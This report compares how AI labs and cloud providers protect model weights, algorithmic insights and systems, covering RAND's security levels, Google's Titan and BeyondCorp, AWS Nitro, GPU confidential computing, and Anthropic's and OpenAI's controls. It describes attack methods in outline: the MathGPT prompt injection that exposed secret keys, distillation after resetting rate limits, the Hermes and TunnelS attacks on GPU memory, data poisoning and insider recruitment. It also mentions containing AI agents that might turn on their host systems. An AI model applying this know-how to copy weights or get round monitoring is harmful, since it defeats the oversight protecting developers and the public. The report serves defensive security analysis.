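# How AI developers compare on infrastructure security, and how to judge a security track record

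## What developers have to protect, from whom, and how protection is graded

Infrastructure security means keeping intruders, spies and disloyal staff away from the computers, networks and buildings that an AI developer uses to train and run its models. A developer is any company that trains models at the leading edge. Some developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, are AI labs, whose main business is models. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider, renting out data centres to other companies as Microsoft and Amazon do. People disagree about which of these companies are most secure. Some trust the cloud providers most, some trust the labs most, and some think the ranking hardly matters because none of the companies could stop a capable state.

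Part of the disagreement is about what "secure" means. A company can lose a customer list and keep its models safe, or the other way round, and a defence that stops an amateur hacker may do nothing against an intelligence service.

### What a thief would take

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are probably the most valuable single thing to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains that they are the product of all the computing power, data and research that go into training. The reported training cost was $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights pays none of this, but still needs computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs to know the architecture,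 the layout of the network before training, but may be able to work it out from the weights. The thief can then run the copy without restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper, such as a training recipe or a trick for running a finished model faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such advances halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen insight helps with every model the thief trains from then on, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model. The paper gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole that method before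 its inventors described it in public would have had no model to run, but their advantage would have compounded with each new generation of models. To use a stolen insight, however, the thief needs computers, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them.

Source code implements many of these insights. Programmers also sometimes leave keys to other systems in it. RAND cites a count of 5.5 unprotected passwords, keys or similar secrets for every 1,000 changes saved to GitHub, the code-hosting site. An intruder who can change the code, not just read it, can add a way to get back in later.

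A developer that sells a chatbot also holds customers' names and billing details, and often whatever they typed. Theft of these records exposes customers to fraud or embarrassment but barely affects the developer's technical lead. RAND's analysis deals with the theft of model weights, so a good rating on its scale is weak evidence that a company protects customer records well, particularly those it gives to outside suppliers.

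Internal accounts matter mostly because they give access to other systems. In 2022 an attacker tricked his way into an Uber employee's account, used it to reach the company's security software, and then ran code on other machines. RAND suggests that an attacker with a stolen staff account at an AI developer could reset the counters that limit how many questions a customer can ask a model. The customer could then collect enough answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. The most dangerous accounts may belong to non-technical staff. Experts told RAND that some staff in legal or operations departments have emergency access to encryption keys, which bypasses many other defences.

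### How access control works

Most of the defences come down to deciding who may do what on a system, and then making the decision stick.

Authentication checks that the person logging in is who they claim to be. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof in addition to a password, such as a code on a phone. Attackers can defeat the ordinary kinds. RAND mentions a criminal service, reportedly costing $400 a month, that sends fake messages and gets past both the password and the second factor. Physical security keys, small devices that the user plugs in, resist this much better.

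Under the rule of least privilege, each person and program gets only the permissions the job requires, which limits what an attacker can reach with one stolen account. Experts disagree about how far to apply the rule to model weights. Some of those RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

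Two-party authorisation prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive action alone. It is mainly meant to guard against insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse their legitimate access or whose accounts an attacker has taken over. With this control in place, a dishonest insider needs an accomplice, and an outsider has to take over two accounts instead of one.

Logging records who did what, which lets defenders notice an intrusion or reconstruct it afterwards. It doesn't stop an intrusion by itself, and it helps only if someone reads the logs and the intruder can't erase them.

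An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. A frontier model's size helps the defender, because its weights take up terabytes while the text it sends to customers is tiny. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, exfiltrating them (copying them out without permission) would take 200 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance and nobody noticed. This idealised estimate assumes that there is only one exit and no forgotten backup elsewhere. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps. Some said they were extremely useful and put little burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive to normal work.

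### Five classes of attacker and 38 ways in

Whether a developer's security is enough depends on who is attacking. RAND interviewed about thirty experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
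| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; strong groups making a low-priority attempt |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources and real access | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, with state resources behind them | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
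| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so the same state can appear in two rows. The most capable countries can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether a developer is safe from China or the United States, for instance, therefore depends partly on how badly that country wants what the developer has. The budgets also slightly overstate the cost of an attack, because a state that already owns a stock of hacking tools pays much less for its next operation than the full cost of building those tools.

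RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might get at the weights, in nine categories. It included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

Some attackers break in digitally. At LastPass, a company that stores passwords, they got in through an employee's home computer, where some media software lacked an update that had been available for more than two years. They installed a program that recorded keystrokes to capture the password. Others recruit insiders. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade, and her recruiters won her over through her dislike of US policy in Central America. Recruiters can also hide whom they work for. RAND gives the hypothetical example of an adversary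 who targets an employee worried that AI is advancing too fast, and invents a scheme that would supposedly slow it down.

A third way in is through a company's suppliers. The thieves who took financial information on 110 million customers of the retailer Target started by compromising a heating and ventilation contractor that had access to Target's network. Attackers also sometimes enter the building in person. People posing as overnight cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

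None of these victims trained AI models, and RAND concedes that real cases of attacks peculiar to AI were still scarce. The list is still worth taking seriously because AI developers rely on laptops, contractors and cleaners, as other organizations do. The experts also scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. They rated eight of the 38 vectors as probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5. The scores are pooled opinion, and opinions diverged much more about states than about criminals. RAND thinks that the scores, if they are wrong, understate what attackers can do, because many of its interviewees from national security said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

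### What each security level demands

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. For example, a system at SL3 can likely thwart an OC3 operation. For each level, RAND drew up a benchmark, a list of the measures it judged to be the minimum. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it.

SL1 should stop amateurs but is inadequate against anyone more capable. An organisation at this level uses multifactor authentication, applies least privilege, logs access and relies on commercial security products, since building its own would probably introduce new vulnerabilities.

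SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals. The weights now stay on servers, never on laptops. Staff need hardware security keys for sensitive actions, the system logs all of them, and outsiders test the defences. Most of this is good industry practice applied without gaps. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at this level.

SL3 adds protection against insiders and crime syndicates. Authorised staff can work with the weights only through software that makes illegitimate copying difficult, and more than one person must approve sensitive access. The company runs a programme to detect insider threats, hires elite teams to attack it with inside knowledge, and puts two independent layers of security between an attacker and the weights. Insiders and syndicates share a level because robust defence against either costs about the same, but the measures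 only partly overlap. A company might therefore be strong against one and weak against the other, which an SL3 rating alone would not show.

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. The developer has to assume that the attacker knows of many software flaws that nobody else has found, so it moves critical protections into hardware. It puts physical limits on outgoing data, isolates the storage of the weights, and uses confidential computing, in which the chip shields data even while computing with it. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

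SL5 requires eight layers, a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, and supervision of everyone who enters. Even with these measures, RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

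A security level applies to a whole system, and the least protected route to the weights determines it. RAND points out that a thief who finds a less guarded copy of the weights will take that one, however well the developer protects the main store. Extra spending against hackers does not make up for gaps in physical security or staff vetting. Developers also keep weights in several settings, including training, research, internal use and the online service for customers, and sometimes on another organisation's premises. A developer that reaches SL3 in one setting but SL1 in another is at SL1 overall, because a thief can target the weaker setting.

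The word "likely" in the definitions leaves room for some attacks to succeed. If a defence stops nine attempts in ten, and we assume for simplicity that the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. RAND gives no such figures for its levels, but it warns that its feasibility scores refer to a single operation and that repeated attempts raise the odds of success.

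A security level is defined by which attackers would fail, while its benchmarks are a list of measures to take. Many claims about security probably treat meeting the benchmarks as proof of reaching the level. But a company could take every measure and still have a hole, or skip one and reach the same outcome by another method. RAND wrote that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and nobody becomes certified by following them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, calls the benchmarks "preliminary" and says they "roughly achieve" each level. Two years later, in *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) still listed as work to be done a standard that would spell out what each level concretely requires and how an organisation could verify that it complies.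 Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and, as they disclose, could profit if such standards spread. That is a reason for some caution about the remedy, though RAND's own disclaimer already shows that the gap exists.

Experts disagree more about the upper levels than the lower ones, so placing a developer at SL4 means taking a side in a dispute. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

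### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

Many of these protections depend on the weights being one large file that a company can lock up in a few places. Insights, by contrast, are spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of the people who use them every day. Some of the most valuable are also very small. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Egress limits cannot prevent leaks through conversation.

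The 2026 extension lists 44 attack vectors, most of them taken from the earlier work. The six new ones are former employees, coaxing information out of staff in conversation, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights. Experts rated several of the 44 as feasible even for an OC1 amateur, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these rely on the defender's mistakes and require little skill.

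Five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker and add to the measures for weights. They are organised around compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 the company informally shares insights only with the teams that need them. At ISL3 it sets up formal compartments with lists of who may enter, bans personal devices from AI research and monitors staff behaviour for signs of trouble. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, so that a planted spy reaches only one area of research, and employees face travel rules and checks when they leave secure rooms. At ISL5 nobody may work in two of the top compartments or work remotely on the protected insights, and the list of measures includes living quarters on site.

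It is hard to picture a commercial lab running like that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, which strict compartments prevent. The experts mostly agreed that the upper levels were expensive and that strong protection had its uses, but disagreed about whether protecting insights was worth the expense. A company might reasonably settle for SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, so a single grade for a lab's security doesn't show which secrets it covers.

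### Break-ins are not jailbreaks

Public discussion often confuses infrastructure security with a model's resistance to misuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. Getting around a refusal with prompts is called jailbreaking. The user does this from an ordinary account, without breaking into any system, and obtains an answer, not the model's weights. RAND excludes the misuse of legitimate access from its scope, so its levels do not measure how easily a model can be jailbroken, and jailbreak test results are little help in judging whether a contractor could steal the weights.

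Gekker and colleagues describe how "AI security" at first meant mainly the study of inputs that fool a model, such as doctored images, and of tampering with training data. As models became valuable and began to act on their own, the term expanded to include protecting the weights and containing AI agents that might turn against the systems they run on. A headline about an "AI security failure" could now refer to any of these problems.

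Safeguards against misuse depend on the security of the model's weights, but not the reverse. Refusals, usage monitoring and bans on abusive accounts protect the public only while the developer controls the model, and a thief with a copy of the weights can bypass them.

A few attacks fall into both categories. RAND lists distillation as a way to steal a model, although the attacker may do nothing more than ask the model questions as an ordinary user. Researchers used similar means to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, through ordinary paid access. Attackers can also use prompts to break into computers. MathGPT, an application built on OpenAI's GPT-3, turned users' questions into program code and ran it. An attacker worded his questions so that the resulting code exposed the application's environment variables, settings where programs often store secret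 keys.

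## The case that large cloud providers are the harder targets

In January 2010 Google disclosed that attackers in China had broken into its corporate network the previous month and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, now known as Operation Aurora, also hit at least twenty other large companies. People who trust the big cloud providers most point out that state hackers were attacking these companies years before OpenAI existed or anyone had model weights worth stealing, and that the companies rebuilt their systems in response.

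Supporters of this view also argue from scale. A provider with a very large number of servers can design its own security chip and spread the cost across them, while a lab that rents servers has to use the hardware it is given. Google (2024) says it designs its own server boards, networking equipment and security chips. Its Project Zero team looks for previously unknown software flaws, its Threat Analysis Group tracks hostile groups and their methods, and other staff respond to incidents around the clock. The largest providers also hold government data under accreditation schemes such as FedRAMP, the US government's approval process for cloud services, so outsiders have examined at least some of their defences.

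### Gladstone AI's comparison

In June 2024, Edouard Harris, technology chief at Gladstone AI, told The Washington Times (2024) that security was "far lower" at smaller AI labs than at hyperscalers, the largest cloud operators, such as Google and Microsoft. Gladstone advises US federal agencies, and Harris and his brother Jeremie, its chief executive, had interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers in an inquiry coordinated with the State Department. They had heard of staff working on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks and of people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. At one lab, a security official had reportedly dismissed the risk of Chinese theft because no Chinese model had appeared that resembled the lab's own. This reasoning puzzled the brothers, who saw no reason to expect a thief to reveal the theft.

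This is weak evidence for a ranking. To protect its sources, Gladstone did not link any failing to a particular lab, and it did not say how much lower "far lower" was. Google DeepMind insiders were among those interviewed, so some of the bad habits may have been Google's. It is also unclear which labs Harris meant. The newspaper introduced his remark as a concern that went beyond the major labs, so he may not have meant OpenAI or Anthropic. The State Department said the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views, and the claim is now two and a half years old.

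The providers' own technical papers are a better basis for the case. They are partly meant to reassure customers, but they are specific enough to show what each defence would stop.

### Servers that must prove what they are running

An intruder who alters the software a server runs before its operating system loads can hide beneath everything that runs later. Google designed the Titan chip to guard against this. It serves as a hardware root of trust, meaning that all later checks rely on it. Dark Reading's *Google*, an early article about the chip, presented it as a defence against exploits by nation states, which have the motive and the means to tamper with hardware.

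Google explains the procedure in a paper on boot integrity, last updated in May 2024. Each server needs a credential, a secret key with a certificate signed by Google, before other servers will exchange traffic with it. The credential is stored encrypted on disk, and Titan decrypts it only if the server has started the approved software. Titan first takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the boot firmware. The firmware then fingerprints the core of the operating system, and each layer does the same for the next before handing over control. If any fingerprint is wrong, the credential stays locked and the server gets no work until an automated repair fixes it.

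Google can use the same mechanism to retire a flawed version. If researchers find a hole in version A of the operating system, Google distributes version B, issues new credentials that unlock only under B, and revokes the old ones. Any server still running A then drops out of the fleet. Titan's firmware can also have flaws, so Google numbers the chip's keys by firmware version. Firmware version 7 can obtain the keys for versions up to 7, but not the key for version 8. After fixing a serious flaw in version 7, Google ties new credentials to version 8, so a chip with the old firmware cannot open them.

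Someone with physical access might still attach a device to the wiring between the processor and Titan and capture the credential after decryption. Google includes this attacker in its threat model and, in 2024, was still developing a standard defence. Until that exists, security against this attack depends largely on restricting access to the machines. Google's data centres have biometric identification, metal detectors, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection. Where Google keeps servers in another company's building, it adds its own cameras and biometric checks to the landlord's security.

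### Code that one employee cannot slip in

Titan can confirm that a server started the right operating system, but a dishonest engineer could still run a program there that copies data out. Google tries to prevent this with a check called Binary Authorization for Borg, which it describes in a separate paper from May 2024. Borg is the system that assigns work to Google's servers.

An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer has to approve it. A locked-down build system, separated from the staff who use it, turns the source code into a runnable program and attaches a signed certificate recording which code went in. The program runs under a service identity, which determines what data it can reach. Before Borg issues the credentials for that identity, it compares the program's certificate with the rules for the service. If the program came from unreviewed code, Borg blocks it,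 even when the person launching it has full permission to do so. At least once a day, another check covers programs that are already running.

Google requires two people to authorise a software change, although a careless reviewer could still let a malicious one through. It also keeps the source code for at least 18 months, so investigators can trace a malicious program to its author.

The check has exceptions. During an outage, engineers can override it with an emergency flag, but they have to submit a reason, and the system logs the event and alerts the central security team. Services with no access to sensitive data can have looser rules or none. The exception that matters most for AI is for machine learning code. Google considers human review before deployment a poor fit for its "iterative development" and says that "alternative controls" compensate, but doesn't describe them.

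### Access that depends on the person and the device

After Operation Aurora, Google stopped trusting users just because they were connected to the office network. Its BeyondCorp system checks requests to each internal application separately. Employees must use a managed device with its own certificate and up-to-date software, and connect from an expected network and location. They must also log in with physical security keys, which have replaced one-time codes. Some sensitive operations also require a second engineer's approval.

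A criminal who tricks an employee out of a password still lacks the key and the laptop. Someone who takes control of the laptop while its owner is logged in has a much better chance, and a dishonest employee passes every check. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who took confidential files about the company's AI computing systems, had legitimate access to them.

BeyondCorp also differs from RAND's benchmarks for its higher security levels, SL4 and SL5. Each Google service checks every request, so the services do not rely mainly on firewalls or on dividing the internal network into sections. RAND's benchmarks call for keeping weights in isolated places with physical limits on outgoing data. A company can do both, but evidence that it checks requests well does not show that it isolates its weights.

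### Keeping the cloud operator out

A lab that rents servers also has to worry about insiders at the cloud provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced its Nitro System in 2017 to deal with this. Nitro moves storage, networking and management onto dedicated cards, and leaves only a minimal hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server among several customers. AWS states that nobody can log in to the underlying servers or read a customer's memory, and that even its most privileged staff can do maintenance only through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. According to AWSInsider (2024), AWS makes the same claim about servers with GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) and with its own AI chips, and lists model weights among the data its operators must be unable to reach.

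AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design of its Nitro System. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the report, assessed seven claims, including that no employee can log in to a host and that hosts run only tested and signed software. Redford and Kuan interviewed several experienced Nitro engineers, including the principal engineer, and read internal design documents. They found nothing in the design that undermined any of the claims. An operator's permissions expire quickly, and quotas cap how many machines one person can affect. The design also has no emergency procedure for bypassing security, so it is stricter in that respect than Google's check on new code, although the two systems protect different things.

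The review did not include hands-on testing. The hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and the physical security of the buildings were out of scope, and NCC Group said it could not attest that Amazon had built what the documents described. AWS later wrote that third parties such as NCC Group had "independently validated" its approach, which was fair as a statement about the design but could easily be mistaken for a claim that the running system had been tested. Amazon has since done some work on the hypervisor, and slides from AWS (2026) list the launch that year of the Nitro Isolation Engine, which comes with a mathematical proof that it keeps customers' virtual machines apart. A proof is much stronger assurance than an interview, but it covers only the properties its makers wrote down and would not help against a thief with a valid password.

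### Confidential computing on GPUs

Nitro protects customers by removing the operator's means of access. Confidential computing on GPUs, which RAND includes in its SL4 benchmark, aims to have the chips keep the operator out. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how this works on recent Nvidia hardware. The main processor and the GPU form a protected zone that excludes the hypervisor and the cloud operator. The chips encrypt data sent between them, and GPUs within the same zone also encrypt their traffic with one another.

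The weak point is the GPU's memory, where the weights are stored unencrypted. The GPU reads them every time it generates a token, and decrypting them each time would slow it down far too much. The hardware controls which programs can read that memory, but an attacker who probes the device directly or bypasses its firmware could recover the weights. The protection also has to cover every machine in the cluster, because a single unprotected server or incompatible chip breaks it.

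Without confidential computing, attackers have more options. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes, in which an eavesdropper on the connection between processor and GPU could reconstruct a neural network exactly. In another, TunnelS, a second machine with altered driver software copied GPU memory during idle moments, without interrupting the model's work. Both attacks are easier because AI software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable sequence. An attacker with only raw memory can use that order to work out which numbers belong where.

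Jain and colleagues estimate that confidential computing causes a slowdown of roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and say that most models in service run without it for this reason. They cite no survey to support "most", and they have some reason to stress the gap because they are promoting a rival method, which scrambles the layout of the weights. Still, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked implementing confidential computing as the fourth most important priority in AI security, which they probably would not have done if developers already used it everywhere.

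These weaknesses partly support the large providers' case, because several of the attacks need someone inside the building or on the provider's internal network. The safety of the weights therefore depends on how well the host guards both, and the large providers have been doing that the longest.

### What the tenant still has to secure

Cloud companies split security work with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. The provider secures the building, the hardware and the software that separates one customer from another, and the customer secures everything it puts on top.

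If a lab loads its weights onto a rented AWS server and Nitro works as described, no Amazon employee can read them. But a lab engineer with an administrator account on that virtual machine can log in and copy the weights, which Amazon's systems would treat as a customer using its own property. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers to build a locked-down machine image that also shuts out their own staff and whose contents they can verify. The lab has to choose to do this and design the image for its own workload. It also decides whether to encrypt some kinds of storage, because AWS still offers unencrypted volumes.

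Hosts cannot vet a lab's recruits either. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that people might seek jobs there under a false identity to get at proprietary information, and that outsiders might pressure its employees to hand over data. Someone hired that way would have a genuine account. So the large providers' engineering protects a lab best against attacks on the hardware and against the provider's own staff, and much less against stolen accounts, careless code and disloyal employees at the lab.

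### Who hosts whom

By late 2026 the two best-known AI labs were each renting compute from many companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that Anthropic had signed dozens of contracts, some with former cryptocurrency miners and data-centre startups. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, describes one of these contracts, with the newly launched company Volta.

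OpenAI has a similar list of suppliers. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an overview on a German investor site, puts OpenAI's commitments to five suppliers at more than $730 billion. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also agreed to rent capacity from TensorWave, a smaller cloud company. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it has leased a data-centre campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company.

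The figures for Anthropic's largest hosts come from its share-offering documents, as reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

| Lab | Host | Reported commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SpaceX, parent company of xAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Hindustan Times |
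| Anthropic | Google | $111.1 billion, to 2033 | Observer |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $31.4 billion, to 2033 | Observer |
| Anthropic | Volta | $10 billion over six years | Stanciuc |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion over about five years from 2027 | *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* |
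| OpenAI | Amazon | $138 billion | *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | More than $20 billion | *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 megawatts over six years | Dina |

Many of these sums are upper limits, and some of the capacity does not exist yet. The sums also don't show which sites hold complete copies of the most valuable weights, which a thief would want to know.

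Ranking AI labs against cloud providers makes less sense when the labs rent from those providers. When Anthropic runs Claude in a Google data centre, Google provides the physical security. The two companies can differ there only in the layers above, in how they handle accounts, code and staff, and Google's advantage in chips and buildings is little evidence of how well either company handles these.

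The long list of hosts also weakens the argument that labs inherit the big providers' security. If a lab keeps one copy of its weights with Amazon and another with a new startup, a thief can target the startup, whose defences then determine the lab's level on RAND's scale. Even a very careful new startup can't have fifteen years of experience with state attackers. A lab could reduce the risk by keeping its best models with its most trusted hosts, or by using the others only for less sensitive work.

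Several of the hosts are also competitors. The parent company of xAI is now one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned that the major cloud providers sell rival models and might favour them. Anthropic was worried about prices and access to computing capacity, not theft, but a lab that stores its main asset on a rival's machines also has good reason to want designs like Nitro, and to want checks that they work as described. Punto Informatico's *Nuovi modelli AI di OpenAI anche su Google Cloud* reports that Google Cloud now also offers OpenAI's latest models to selected customers. If they run on Google's own servers, the weights of GPT-6 Astra are stored in the data centres of one of OpenAI's main competitors.

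### Where size works against the defender

Large companies have more employees, products and forgotten systems than small ones, and an attacker needs only one way in. At Microsoft, for example, state hackers used an old signing key in the Storm-0558 intrusion and a neglected test account in the Midnight Blizzard intrusion. Both intrusions happened before Harris named Microsoft as one of the companies with better security.

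Google has a partial reply to this. Its servers are fairly uniform, and most of its code passes through the same review and build systems, so it can apply a new rule almost everywhere at once, which a company with many mismatched systems could not do. Uniformity also creates a risk, because an attacker who corrupted a central system, such as the one that issues credentials, could reach a great deal. Google reduces this risk, but doesn't remove it, by running some of its most sensitive services on dedicated machines.

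It is also unclear how far these protections cover the providers' own AI research. Nitro keeps Amazon's staff away from customers' data, but Amazon's AI researchers still have access to the company's own models because their work requires it. Google requires the Borg check for any service that can reach user data or other sensitive information, which presumably includes the weights of Gemini, its main model. But the people who build Gemini constantly write and revise machine-learning code, the kind of work that Google exempts from routine human review.

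## The case that specialised AI labs protect their models better

People who trust the AI labs most argue that a lab's models are easier to protect because it can arrange its accounts, servers and offices around guarding one main asset, its model weights. Google has to protect email, maps, advertising and phones as well as Gemini. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, said that the weights got more attention and security resources than anything else in the company. Labs can also hire some of the experience that the cloud providers built up, as Anthropic did with Clinton, who had spent 11 years at Google.

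Anthropic's *Frontier model security*, from July 2023, called for securing frontier models "to levels far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". Anthropic later expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees working on security. In May 2025 it reported 5.2 per cent, including people in "security-adjacent" roles.

A smaller company can also change direction quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April 2026 and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and the product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. A company that also runs a search engine or an online shop would find it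 much harder to pause most of its new products.

### How Anthropic's controls fit together

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, which become stricter as models become more dangerous. It activated the third level, ASL-3, for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new security controls, and Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten notable ones.

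A criminal who tricked an Anthropic engineer into giving away a password would still need a hardware key and a laptop that Anthropic manages and has approved. The key is tied to the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot capture everything needed to log in. The criminal could try to infect the engineer's laptop, but it runs only software on an approved list. Anthropic claims only that this control, together with its detection software, blocks less sophisticated malware, so a more skilled attacker might still get through.

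Suppose an attacker steals the digital token that keeps an engineer logged in. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, so he cannot use the token from his own computer. Cloud accounts with special privileges also require a new login every hour. To reach the model's weights, he has to use a physical key and give a written reason, and a second employee has to approve the request when it is made. The permission then expires automatically. If he has broken into a less sensitive system instead, divisions within the network should keep him from moving on to the weights.

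Someone with access to the weights still has to get them out. Cloud rules stop anyone from saving them to storage outside the protected area, and egress limits slow a transfer over the network. Central monitoring checks for unusual activity throughout.

Anthropic also protects the code around the weights. In its most important repositories, some changes need extra reviews, engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and a named team owns each critical part. Google exempts machine learning code from routine human review. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

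Most of these measures are also used outside AI labs. Google has had hardware keys, managed laptops and second approvals for years, and Anthropic says that many of its controls copy those of other security-conscious organisations. It describes its egress limits as more unusual and experimental. In 2025 it called them "preliminary" and expected to lower them until it would be very difficult for a thief to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

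Anthropic's controls are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes states that target it specifically, and also "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. This includes engineers who are entitled to use the two-party procedure. The procedure makes it harder for them to steal the weights, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would stop them. RAND's SL3 covers both crime syndicates and insiders, so Anthropic's claim seems to fall between SL2 and SL3.

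*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the corporate spies Anthropic promised to withstand include any working for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all serve Claude to customers from their own clouds. Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, including insider protections, audit logs and approval for access, and Amazon's Nitro design should also help. The promise could still hold as worded if these companies' executives and senior engineers count as sophisticated insiders because they can get access to the machines. But it would then not cover the people at a rival who are best placed to copy Claude's weights.

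Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the appendix on weight security lists ten controls that match those in February's report. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without indicating which six. It has a good reason, since a list of exceptions would help a thief, but outsiders can't tell whether the caveats are trivial.

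### What other developers have said

In a June 2024 post, OpenAI said that its research systems block outgoing connections except to approved destinations, and that more than one person has to approve access to stored research weights. The storage connects to the research systems through private links, which reduces its exposure to the internet. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened internal access, partly in response to the rise of DeepSeek. Staff could discuss certain projects only with colleagues who had been told about them, some rooms required a fingerprint scan, and some technology was kept on offline computers. These measures resemble the compartments that RAND's 2026 extension recommends for protecting insights.

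OpenAI described blocking outgoing traffic by default more than two years before Anthropic listed the same measure among the results of its 2026 effort. OpenAI may have been ahead on this measure, or the companies may have been describing different kinds of system.

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta each published a safety framework in 2025, and all three are much less specific about controls. Google DeepMind recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 to SL4. xAI claims that its security is sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Meta promises to limit access to high-risk models and protect them against theft, though this is irrelevant to its Llama models, whose weights it had already released publicly.

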